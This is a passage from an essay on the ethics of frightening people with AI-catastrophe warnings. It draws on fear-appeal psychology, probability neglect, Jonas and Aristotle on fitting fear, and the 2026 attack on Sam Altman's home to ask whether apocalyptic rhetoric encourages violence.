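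The change was smaller than this makes it sound. People chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered afterward. The results cover the 89 who did both. People who left early or skipped the second survey may have found the talk less convincing.

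Kestin and Soares describe the change as belief updating because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them. People's stated beliefs did change, but "updating" suggests that they were responding to evidence. Greater confidence doesn't show that, since a good speaker can make people more confident without giving them evidence.

A better argument is that the talk had the most effect on people who knew least about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. New arguments should have more effect on people who haven't heard them, and Kestin did raise counterarguments with Soares. But newcomers may also be easier to impress, so the pattern fits either explanation.

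The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates. Nobody measured fear, so the study doesn't show whether fear affected the change. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the same arguments with or without the frightening parts, measure their fear, and question them again a month later.

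If the evidence supports an estimate between a fraction of a percent and about 20 percent, the audience's mean of 56.9 percent after Soares spoke was much too high. But their mean was almost as high before he spoke, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which makes a higher answer reasonable.

### Is there evidence of probability neglect about AI?

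Neither study tested whether people react like Fay. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same frightening story, telling some that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and others that it is 50 percent, and comparing how afraid they became. If the two groups were equally afraid, that would be evidence of probability neglect.

There is evidence that AI warnings raise people's estimates of the risk, and fairly good evidence that they don't make individuals care less about other harms. Probability neglect in response to AI warnings remains a reasonable guess based on experiments on other dangers.

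Some people may make the opposite mistake and treat the probability as zero. Sunstein describes a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million. Yet over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1 percent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs and mental health raise more concern. Most of an advocate's audience may therefore ignore a warning of extinction rather than be terrified by it.

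### What an advocate can do

Telling people the probability is not enough to make them take it into account. Everyone in the shock experiment knew the probability, and it hardly affected what they would pay. Numbers seem to work better when people have something to compare them with. Sunstein mentions attempts to overcome probability neglect with visual aids and lists of more familiar risks, and the people who chose between real shocks had both a picture and an alternative.

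Ann could compare the yearly risk that her estimate implies with a 40-year-old's ordinary chance of dying that year. She should give the period as well as the number. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is about 0.003 percent per day, which sounds negligible. A critic who quoted only the daily figure would mislead people, as would an advocate who quoted no figure.

Sunstein gives governments different advice. He says that to raise concern about a genuine danger, they should draw attention to the worst case and not emphasize statistics. This may work, but on Noggle's 1996 account, an advocate who does it hoping that people will overlook the probability is manipulating them.

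Ann can also describe ways the disaster might not happen. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance of something else. Companies might never build systems more capable than people, or might build them and keep them under control. An early accident might persuade governments to stop the work in time. If she describes only the catastrophe in detail, her audience can easily picture only that future. She should say roughly how likely she thinks the other futures are, because a detailed story about a lucky escape can also seem likelier than it is.

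Ben, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, would have less to say about the alternatives, but he should still say it. If he can't think of any way for things to go well, he should ask himself why he gives that a 10 percent chance.

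## Must a frightening warning offer a remedy?

Suppose Ann has told an audience that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, compared it with familiar risks, and described how things might go well. A man asks what he is supposed to do about it. If she has no good answer, some critics will say she shouldn't have frightened him, and others will say he is about to stop listening.

### Fear and hope in Aristotle

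Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains how an orator can frighten an audience and when the attempt will fail. People who think nothing can happen to them are not afraid. Neither are people who have suffered so much that they no longer care about the future, like men nearly dead from a flogging. Aristotle says that fear requires "some faint expectation of escape". His evidence is that fear makes people think about what they can do, and nobody does that when things are hopeless.

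This doesn't show that every warning needs a remedy, because a person can expect to escape by luck. In Fritz's hospital example, someone waiting for news of an operation can be afraid and hopeful even though they can't do anything. Ann's estimate leaves a 90 percent chance of escape, so the man at the back can be afraid even if he is powerless. Aristotle's condition isn't met only if she convinces him that catastrophe is certain.

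To deliberate about something, people must think they can affect it, which fear doesn't require. If Ann's listeners have hope but no remedy, they may be afraid and have nothing useful to think about.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Psychologists have studied this situation mostly through fear appeals, which are persuasive messages that stress a danger to arouse fear and usually recommend an action. *The Wages of Fear* (McQueen 2018) gives the example of a 1987 Australian television advertisement in which the Grim Reaper bowls a ball at ten people standing like pins. A voice says that AIDS could kill more Australians than the Second World War did, and that viewers can help stop it by having one safe partner or always using condoms.

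In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which someone who sees a frightening warning goes through up to three steps.

1. She judges the threat, asking how severe it is and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks it is small, she ignores the message.
2. If she thinks the threat is great, she judges the recommended action. She asks whether it would work, which psychologists call response efficacy, and whether she is able to do it, which they call self-efficacy.
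3. If she answers yes to both questions, she tries to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. If she answers no to either, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the threat isn't real, or accuse the messenger of manipulating her.

The advertisement does well at every step, because condoms work and most people can use them. Ann's warning stops after the first step. On this model, the man at the back is likely to control his fear, perhaps by calling her a fear-monger. But Ann can't infer that critics who call her one are frightened, because someone with good reason to think she exaggerates would say the same.

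### Do warnings without a remedy backfire?

If the model is right, a frightening message without a good remedy can be worse than no message. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, found no sign of this. It combined 127 papers, which covered 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person who saw the appeal would be ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the appeal had no effect.

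Fear appeals worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective and that they could do it, and when people had to act only once. But Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

Other psychologists read the evidence differently. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, conclude that it does not support positive effects of fear appeals. They argue that threatening people doesn't help unless response efficacy and self-efficacy are both high. Few experiments test this directly. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found six studies that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response and measured behavior. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating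 Belief Falsehood*, reply that fear appeals do change behavior in laboratory experiments.

Public bodies are also divided. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a warning works if it changes attitudes and intentions, or only if it changes behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw one without the fear appeal.

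Leaving out the remedy probably weakens a warning, but the evidence does not show that doing so reliably drives people away. It is also unclear how far the research applies to AI, because much of it concerns dangers such as infection and smoking, which people can greatly reduce by changing their own behavior.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna tested this question on AI in her master's research at the University of Oxford, which she described in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because they got out of control. One version described only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The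 fourth group was a control.

She then asked people to rate the risk from 1 to 7 and to estimate how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years. She also asked whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, whether they would support a six-month pause in some AI development, and whether they intended to read and talk about the risks. To see what explained the differences, she measured the emotions people felt, how credible they found the article, and how effective they thought regulation would be.

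| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fearful | Fear, partly offset by the article's lower credibility |
| Support for a regulator | Hopeful, but not significantly ahead | Credibility and the belief that regulation would work |
| Support for a pause | Fearful | Fear, while hope reduced support |
| Intention to read and talk about the risks | Fearful and hopeful, with small effects | Strong emotion of either kind |

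The fearful article noticeably raised perceived risk. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the groups were the same size, that is about 27 people instead of 6. The share of its readers who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

The results only partly fit the extended parallel process model. Readers found the fearful article less credible, as one would expect if some were controlling their fear by doubting the messenger. But they didn't disengage. They were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information, and they supported regulation more.

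The survey's design may explain some of this. People answered questions about a regulator and a pause just after reading the article, so the questions supplied readers of the fearful version with the remedies it left out. Ann's audience would have to think of a regulator themselves.

The belief that regulation would work is also harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because it was not randomly assigned. People who already liked regulation may have been more likely both to think it would work and to support it.

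A more basic problem is that the study used only one article for each emotion. The articles may have differed in other ways, such as how well they were written, and any of these could have caused the differences between groups. Johanna says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and asks readers to interpret her results cautiously. She also measured only what people said immediately after reading.

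Trippenbach and colleagues measured something closer to action in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last.

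Two of the authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. One works at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They know what campaigns need, but they also have a professional interest in finding a message that mobilizes people.

The method only compares messages with each other, so a message that comes last might still persuade many people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, and one poor message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The test compared topics rather than messages with and without a remedy, so it doesn't show whether extinction warnings would have done better if they had told people what to do.

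Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public pressure over jobs and children could lead to laws that also reduce the more extreme risks. This would work only if the same law helped with both kinds of risk. A tax credit for retraining workers would do nothing to prevent extinction. An advocate who talks about jobs when she is really worried about extinction also risks attaching people's fear to the wrong object, as Ann did with the factory robot.

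### Remedies that work but are out of reach

A smoker who hears that cigarettes cause cancer can greatly reduce the risk by quitting. Climate campaigns rarely have such a remedy to recommend. Wanyi Xin's doctoral thesis, *Appealing to Emotions in Environmental Campaigns* (2025), advises campaigners to limit appeals to fear, partly because they are likely to make people disengage. Xin gives the main reason in *On the difficulty in fearing well about climate change* (*Environmental Values*), which PhilPeople lists under the name Wendy Xin.

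Almost no individual can bring about the actions that would do a lot about climate change, such as carbon taxes and agreements between governments, and the actions an individual can take, such as giving up meat, do very little. People who hear a frightening climate message are therefore likely to answer no to one of the model's two questions about the remedy, which are whether it would work and whether they could carry it out.

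One objection is that individual actions do more than they seem to. The philosopher Garrett Cullity estimates that the emissions of an average person in a rich country will cause more than a quarter of a death. Xin accepts that this could be morally important. But a fear appeal has just shown people a ruined planet, and preventing a quarter of a death won't make that prospect much less frightening.

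Campaigners could instead tell people that the situation is improving, but Xin cites research showing that news of a plateau in emissions growth made people more hopeful and less motivated, because they thought the risk was smaller. In Johanna's experiment, the hopeful article likewise raised perceived risk less than the fearful one. But it raised support for regulation at least as much, so hope doesn't always make people complacent.

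Others think the solution is to frighten people less. Ballet, Bazin and Petit (2023) argue in *The Ecology of Fear and Climate Change* that intense fear prevents action while moderate fear makes it possible. But moderately frightened people still need something to do, so reducing their fear does not resolve Xin's difficulty.

### Does the same difficulty arise for AI?

Advocates who worry about AI catastrophe often propose laws that require safety tests, a regulator that can block dangerous systems, a pause in development, or a treaty between the leading countries. An ordinary listener can't bring about any of these alone, and she has no personal step to take like giving up meat. If she stops using a chatbot, she reduces a company's revenue by a trivial amount and probably doesn't affect whether it builds a dangerous system.

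In other respects AI is easier. To stop climate change, billions of people would have to change how they travel, heat their homes and produce food. Only a few companies can currently afford to build the most capable AI systems, so a law binding those companies might remove much of the danger without most households having to change anything. But the law would have to be enforceable, and companies in other countries might carry on. Anyone who thinks no government could enforce it will doubt that it would work, however many people supported it.

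The small number of companies also gives some listeners real power. An engineer who works on these systems can refuse to help with a project or report a failed safety test, and a legislator can introduce a bill. For them, the remedy may be effective and within reach. Ann should have much more specific advice for them than for a general audience.

Everybody else could contribute to a successful campaign. Suppose a million people campaign for a treaty and together reduce the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. On average, each of them has reduced it by one part in a hundred million, which is too little for anyone to notice in her own safety. But one percent of eight billion people is 80 million, so the campaign saves 80 million lives in expectation, or 80 for each campaigner. Campaigning would then be one of the most valuable things most of them ever did.

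So Xin's difficulty does carry over, but it is more about what motivates people than whether they have good reasons to act. Campaigning will barely help someone who wants to stop being afraid, but it may be well worth doing for someone who wants to do her share for other people, although the calculation assumes the campaign succeeds, and many fail.

Xin similarly proposes that climate campaigners could appeal to people's fear of moral corruption, that is, of knowing what they ought to do and making excuses for not doing it. Voting or changing one's diet is an effective remedy for that, whatever happens to the climate. An AI researcher might likewise fear becoming someone who noticed a danger and kept quiet. But an advocate who makes this appeal should be clear about which danger the remedy addresses, because speaking up may keep the researcher's conscience clear without making the system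 any safer.

### McQueen's case for fearing well

McQueen, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks campaigners who stop using fear are making a mistake. People don't pay much attention to climate change because it is complicated and its worst effects are distant, and fear can make them pay attention. She considers three objections: that fear misleads people about risks, that it shuts down debate, and that it makes people give up. She replies to the first that many climate warnings correct people's tendency to underestimate the danger, and to the second that a warning can present several possible responses and leave people to argue about them. She takes the third objection most seriously.

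McQueen takes her solution from Aristotle. An advocate should expect resistance from both confident and resigned people. Confident people think nothing bad will happen to them, so the advocate should show them that bad things have happened to people like them. Resigned people think nothing can be done. Their resignation is appropriate if they are right, but if they are wrong, the advocate should give them reasons to hope. McQueen follows the scholar Michael Pfau in calling the result civic fear, a shared fear that leads citizens to deliberate.

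Her account fits AI quite well, except that nobody has yet been through an AI catastrophe, so advocates can't point to earlier victims. They can point to smaller accidents and attacks, but must be clear that these are smaller.

McQueen anticipates much of Xin's difficulty. She accepts that changes in individual behavior will achieve little without political action, so she recommends that advocates tell people how to influence governments, for example by joining a movement. Listeners then have to judge whether they can make themselves heard and whether politicians will respond. Trippenbach and colleagues give some reason for optimism about the second question, citing research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. But this count leaves out the groups that failed, so it is a poor guide to listeners' chances.

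McQueen also argues, against the usual advice, that a recommended action need not be easy. It only has to be within people's power, though it may take courage. She suggests asking an audience how future generations will remember them, as Churchill did in 1940. This may work less well for extinction, which would leave nobody to remember them, although people who survive because of a treaty could be grateful for it.

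She reports preliminary evidence that messages about climate change motivate people most when they evoke fear and then hope. In Johanna's experiment, the article that moved from fear to hope came between the other two on perceived risk and did not produce significantly more support for a regulator than either. The experiment tested only one such article, so it is weak evidence against the sequence.

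### Leaving out a remedy and overstating one

Leaving the solution out of a warning usually only makes the warning less effective, though people who complain about the omission often sound as though they are accusing the advocate of dishonesty. A forecaster who says that a hurricane is coming, but doesn't tell people to board up their windows, has said nothing false.

An advocate who hides a remedy to keep people frightened is being dishonest. Suppose Ann thinks that a cheap and popular safety test would remove most of the danger, but doesn't mention it because a worried audience donates more. This is manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account.

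Leaving out the remedy can also distort the probability. Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance that governments will act in time. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent if they do and 18 percent if they don't, so her overall estimate is 10 percent. If she quotes 18 percent without mentioning that it assumes governments don't act in time, she exaggerates the danger. If she quotes only 10 percent, she is honest but leaves out the most useful thing she believes, that government action would cut the risk by a factor of nine. If she gave all three numbers, people could see how much the remedy would help without being promised that it will happen.

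Overstating a remedy is more likely to be dishonest. Suppose Ann tells the man at the back that her petition will stop companies from building dangerous systems, though she thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing anything. She has lied to him, and if he goes home reassured, she has also made him less afraid than she thinks he should be.

Advocates can honestly keep people going when the odds are poor, even though the extended parallel process model gives them a reason to exaggerate a remedy's chances: people act on a danger when they believe that a remedy works, whether or not it does. McQueen describes an injured hiker who correctly thinks she has a 10 percent chance of survival but plans her route and her next vacation as though she will live. An advocate can likewise ask people to work for a treaty as though it will succeed, while telling them that it probably won't.

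Overstating a remedy may not even work for long. People who think a petition has solved the problem have no reason to do anything else. They will also find out fairly soon if the petition fails, whereas it could take decades to discover that someone exaggerated the probability of extinction.

McQueen leaves open whether advocates could be justified in misrepresenting a threat if doing so made citizens more willing to act. She notes that the economist Thomas Schelling suggested climate communicators might have to exaggerate. Misrepresenting a threat would still be dishonest even if it were sometimes permissible, as Noggle thinks manipulation sometimes is.

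An advocate can also overstate a remedy by presenting it as the only one. The philosopher Douglas Walton thinks all fear appeals present a choice between accepting a recommendation and suffering a disaster. McQueen disagrees, and imagines a politician who warns about a hostile neighbor and then discusses diplomacy, sanctions, alliances and military action. Someone who thinks only a worldwide ban can prevent an AI catastrophe may say so. But if she knows many informed people would rely on safety research or regulation instead, she should say that too, just as Ben should admit that most informed people think his estimate of the danger is too high.

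An advocate who sincerely believes that a treaty would remove nearly all the danger, but hasn't considered how anyone would detect cheating, is careless. She overstates the remedy, but she isn't lying.

### When the advocate sees no good remedy

Ben, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, may doubt that anything will prevent it. He should not invent a remedy just because a communications adviser tells him every warning needs one, but he does not have to keep quiet either. His listeners may still want to know what he thinks, for example to help them decide how to spend the next ten years. Whether a fitting fear is worth having when it leads to no action is a separate question.

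He does have to be careful how he describes the situation. "I don't know of anything that is likely to work" is a claim about his own knowledge. "Nothing can be done" is a much stronger claim and, on his own estimate, probably false, because he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that things will go well and some of that may depend on what people do. If he says it anyway, people who could have helped may give up.

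Ben can also recommend the best of the poor options and say how poor it is. He might think a treaty has a 5 percent chance of happening and would halve the danger. That possibility reduces the overall risk from 90 percent to 87.75 percent. This will not reassure the man at the back, but the reduction saves about 180 million lives in expectation. Ben can tell him that this is why he still thinks people should campaign for a treaty, even though he expects them to fail.

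## Can it be wrong to evoke fear that fits?

Suppose Ann's 10 percent estimate is right, and her audience goes home as afraid as the risk merits. One woman sleeps badly for weeks. She doesn't campaign, because she thinks nothing she does will matter. Her fear fits, but Ann may still have been wrong to cause it.

### Moral criticism that bears on fit

Treating the woman's lost sleep as evidence that the danger is small would be the moralistic fallacy. But Yao argues that many ordinary moral criticisms of emotions do not commit it. When we call someone's envy petty or their sadness sentimental, we may mean that the feeling is inaccurate, since part of being sentimental is feeling things inaccurately. Or we may be citing the person's character as evidence that the feeling is inaccurate.

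Yao illustrates the second possibility with an example from the philosopher Iris Murdoch. A woman finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and noisy. She admits that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again, without asking whether contempt is morally permissible. Her jealousy doesn't make the contempt inaccurate, but it is a reason to distrust it. Ann might admit that she enjoys seeing what other people miss, and a critic might admit that he owns shares in AI companies. Both would have a reason to re-examine the evidence.

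Yao also argues that nobody can say what merits fear without relying on values. Even calling bears fearsome, which may seem neutral, assumes that being mauled is bad. Aristotle thought that a brave man would find death in a crucial battle less fearsome because it was noble. People who see no glory in war disagree with him about what is valuable, and neither side is necessarily confusing fit with morality.

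Extinction could divide an audience in the same way. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Someone who expects salvation to follow might accept Ann's 10 percent and be much less afraid than she is. More evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement.

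All these criticisms are about whether a fear fits. On the view Yao defends, a virtuous person would share a fitting fear. If Ann has done something wrong, it must be in causing the fear.

### Is fitting fear good in itself?

Xin doubts that climate campaigners can offer individuals an effective remedy, but doesn't think they should stop frightening people. Xin argues that having emotions that fit the world is good in itself, so campaigners can aim for fitting fear as well as action. These two goods conflict if fitting fear discourages people from acting, and Xin denies that action must always take priority.

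The argument draws on Amia Srinivasan's work on the anger of people who suffer injustice. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, recounts her example of the conservative writer William F. Buckley Jr., who agreed with James Baldwin that the situation was "dastardly" but objected to how Baldwin wanted to deal with it. Srinivasan replies that even if anger makes things worse, critics like Buckley still have to explain why its usefulness should matter more than whether it fits.

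Yao offers some support for the idea that fitting emotions are valuable. She imagines people who numb themselves to grief because it is painful and interferes with their plans, and she finds it monstrous to conclude that they would lose nothing.

The case for this is stronger for grief than for fear, because grief is partly a way of continuing to love someone. But fear can also express love. If a mother believes that her children have a 10 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe and feels nothing at all, something seems to be missing, even if she does everything a frightened mother would do. It is less obvious that she loses anything by being calm about her own death.

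Even so, fitting fear can't always be worth evoking. As Fritz points out, life is full of bad outcomes that nobody can rule out. If fitting fear were always worth evoking, a stranger would do you a favor by reminding you of strokes and house fires every morning.

Srinivasan's case also differs from Ann's because Baldwin's anger was his own. Defending a person's decision to stay angry even though it harms him is different from defending a warning that makes someone else lose sleep. Ann can partly answer this objection by letting people choose whether to hear her warning. Someone who buys a ticket to a lecture on human extinction has agreed to be frightened, at least to some extent, unlike someone who sees a poster about it on the train to work.

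### Jonas's duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas went further, arguing in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people have a duty to make themselves afraid for future generations. The book appeared in German in 1979 and influenced the German Green Party. Ferguson reconstructs Jonas's argument roughly as follows.

1. Modern technology has given people the power to ruin the lives of everyone who comes after them, so they are responsible for those people.
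2. People don't act on a duty unless they feel its force.
3. They naturally fear for themselves and those close to them, but not for strangers who don't yet exist.
4. They must therefore seek out that fear "by an effort of reason and imagination".

Jonas was thinking less of nuclear war than of the gradual exhaustion and pollution of the planet, which he thought would be harder to prevent.

One objection is that nobody can simply decide to be afraid. Ferguson, drawing on Aristotle, replies that people have some control over what they imagine. A driver who once nearly crashed at an intersection can deliberately remember it whenever she approaches. He therefore interprets Jonas's duty as a duty to imagine the catastrophe, which people can do even if they don't feel afraid. He also questions the second step, because people may be able to respond to reasoned argument without being frightened.

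The duty may license more fear than the evidence supports. Jonas wants "merely conjectural and distant forecasts" to move people the way a present danger to themselves or their families would. A forecast can be distant because it concerns strangers in 2200, and conjectural because the catastrophe may never happen. If a death in 2200 is as bad as a death today, imagining those strangers as neighbors corrects a mistake, but treating the conjecture as a fact is still an error. Picturing an empty world doesn't make it more likely, and the arsenic experiment suggests that a vivid picture may make people less sensitive to the odds.

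Jonas partly guards against this. He wrote that what people fear most "is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared", and he called fear a useful first word but not the last. Ann could follow this advice by asking her audience to imagine a catastrophe, notice what they would hate to lose, and then ask how likely it is.

Jonas is less cautious at the end of his book, where he endorses Aristotle's advice to counter the fault one is more prone to by leaning in the opposite direction. If people are complacent, this seems to mean aiming for too much fear. A golfer whose shots always drift left does the same when she aims a little to the right, which works because she can see where the ball lands.

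An advocate usually can't see how frightened her listeners become, and some are more frightened than others to begin with. A speaker who assumed that the audience at the Harvard event was complacent would have been wrong, since their average estimate was already about 50 percent. Jonas's advice is therefore safer for correcting one's own complacency than for correcting an audience's.

Telling people they should be afraid can also put social pressure on them. Ferguson discusses Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at Davos, where she told listeners "I want you to panic". He thinks such demands press people to match their feelings to a group's, but also give them a reason to reconsider whether their feelings fit. Both claims seem right. If everyone at Ann's organization is terrified of AI, a calm new employee should ask what she has missed, but she may also find it hard to say that she has looked again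 and is still calm.

### Distress, and who bears it

There is little evidence about how much distress AI warnings cause. Neither Johanna's experiment nor the survey at Harvard followed people long enough to find lasting distress.

The anecdotes are striking but hard to interpret. In the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that Abrams discusses, a speaker mentions people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". Anyone who believes this is probably suffering. But these people may have reached the belief through their own work, and a trailer probably uses the film's most alarming lines.

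More is known about climate change, where Xin cites evidence that fear and anxiety do the most harm to women and people in poorer countries. Xin sees two injustices in this. Poor and marginalized people face greater danger, so more fear is fitting for them, and that fear harms their well-being. They also have the least power to reduce the danger, so their fear is less likely to lead to anything useful. Xin concludes that campaigners should be especially cautious about frightening them.

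The first injustice carries over only partly to AI. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, though people without money or influence would probably suffer most if someone used AI to seize power. The second carries over more fully. A retired farmer in a country with no AI companies can't even vote for the politicians who regulate them.

Children are the clearest case of people it may be wrong to frighten even when fear fits. A ten-year-old's ordinary risk of dying in a given year is much lower than a 40-year-old's, so the chance of extinction raises it by a much larger proportion. If that proportion determines how much fear fits, the child should be more frightened than the adult, although she can do almost nothing about the danger. Ferguson complains that Jonas never says whether children share the duty to be afraid, or from what age. He also worries that the duty would fall unfairly on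 people who find shared emotion difficult, including some neurodivergent people.

The duty plausibly depends on what a person can do, although whether their fear fits does not. A ten-year-old's fear of extinction may fit as well as anyone's, but adults still have a strong reason not to cause it. People who run AI companies or could regulate them would have the strongest duty. According to Ferguson, Aristotle thought that excessive fearlessness was typical of people with wealth, strength and many friends.

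Advocates should still warn people who have little power. Most adults would want to know about a serious danger to their families, and it would be condescending to keep it from them because they are poor. Politicians are also more likely to act if ordinary people care. But an advocate can tell people about a danger without trying to frighten them as much as possible. A calm account may be enough for the retired farmer.

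### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set fire to an exterior gate. Authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, and that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

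Court filings describe writings in which he expressed hatred of AI and warned of "impending extinction". Federal authorities say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", according to Local News Matters. It allegedly advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI and had acted because of a mental health crisis. At a July hearing, covered in ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been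 suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defense was not seeking diversion at that time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

Abrams argued in July 2026 that apocalyptic language about AI may be making such violence worse. Abrams says that people who think the world is about to end tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams says that this mindset led Moreno-Gama to attack Altman.

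Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Other examples are Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to destroy modern technology, and the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and white supremacists. Abrams mostly blames technology industry leaders for the language, and urges them to be open about the risks but rely on "facts and not fear".

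Advocacy groups condemned the attack. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, another group that warns about AI, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous".

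SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that Altman called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" and suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* might have played a part in the attack.

The groups' statements show that they don't endorse violence, but not whether warnings contributed to it. If the authorities have described Moreno-Gama's writings accurately, he gave his belief in extinction as his reason and chose his target because of it. He might still have been violent without that belief. If Ward is right about the psychosis, illness may explain why Moreno-Gama acted when so many people who hear the same warnings do not. The belief and the illness could both be causes, because delusions often take their content from ideas already around. It isn't possible to separate their effects using one case, and violence of this kind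 is so rare that even a good study might not be able to.

Abrams's other examples are weaker evidence. Kaczynski began sending bombs in 1978, long before warnings about AI catastrophe were common. The Islamic State teaches its followers that violence is right, and white supremacist accelerationists want to hasten society's collapse. Aguirre and PauseAI want to prevent a catastrophe and reject violence as a way to do it.

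Still, a warning could plausibly contribute to violence. Someone who believes that a particular executive is about to get everyone killed may think of killing him as defending other people. The more frightened she is, the more tempting this reasoning becomes, whether or not her fear fits. So an advocate can't answer Abrams merely by showing that the danger is real.

It also doesn't follow that Ann should keep quiet. Suppose a newspaper discovers that a factory is poisoning a river. A reader might attack the manager, but the paper should still publish the story, without printing the manager's home address or suggesting that only his death would save the river. Ann can take similar care by saying that attacking one executive would be wrong, would leave every other company free to continue, and would discredit people working for regulation. Ben has even more reason to say this, because someone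 who hears that catastrophe is 90 percent likely may decide that peaceful methods have already failed.

Abrams's contrast between facts and fear works against Cora, who evokes far more fear than she thinks the facts support. It doesn't work against Ann, because a plain statement that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is itself frightening. To avoid frightening anyone, she would have to play down the danger, as Dev does.

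### How advertisers have to justify fear

Under the UK code for non-broadcast advertising, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, advertisements "must not cause fear or distress without justifiable reason", and even justified fear "should not be excessive". Advertisers also may not use a shocking claim or image merely to attract attention. The code doesn't cover speeches, books or interviews, so most warnings about AI fall outside it, but its test is a useful comparison.

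The ban on excessive fear comes close to the proportionality condition, but it doesn't specify what the fear must be in proportion to. A road safety advertisement might show a graphic crash that makes viewers more afraid than the risk of an ordinary drive merits, but no more afraid than it takes to make them wear seat belts. That fear is excessive relative to the danger but not relative to the advertisement's purpose.

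The requirement of a justifiable reason has less to do with whether the fear fits. Saving lives could be a good reason to frighten people, but it doesn't show that their fear is accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't justify an advertisement either. If a funeral company wrote to every 80-year-old in the country with an accurate estimate of their chance of dying that year, the fear might fit, but the company would struggle to justify causing it.

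If the four advocates and Eli put their warnings on posters, Ann's would probably comply with the code. Cora's would fail because it is far more frightening than the evidence supports. Ben's would fail despite his sincerity, because the code also requires advertisers to hold evidence for their factual claims. Eli chose his video only because it got the most signatures, so he would have trouble giving a justifiable reason for its frightening scenes.

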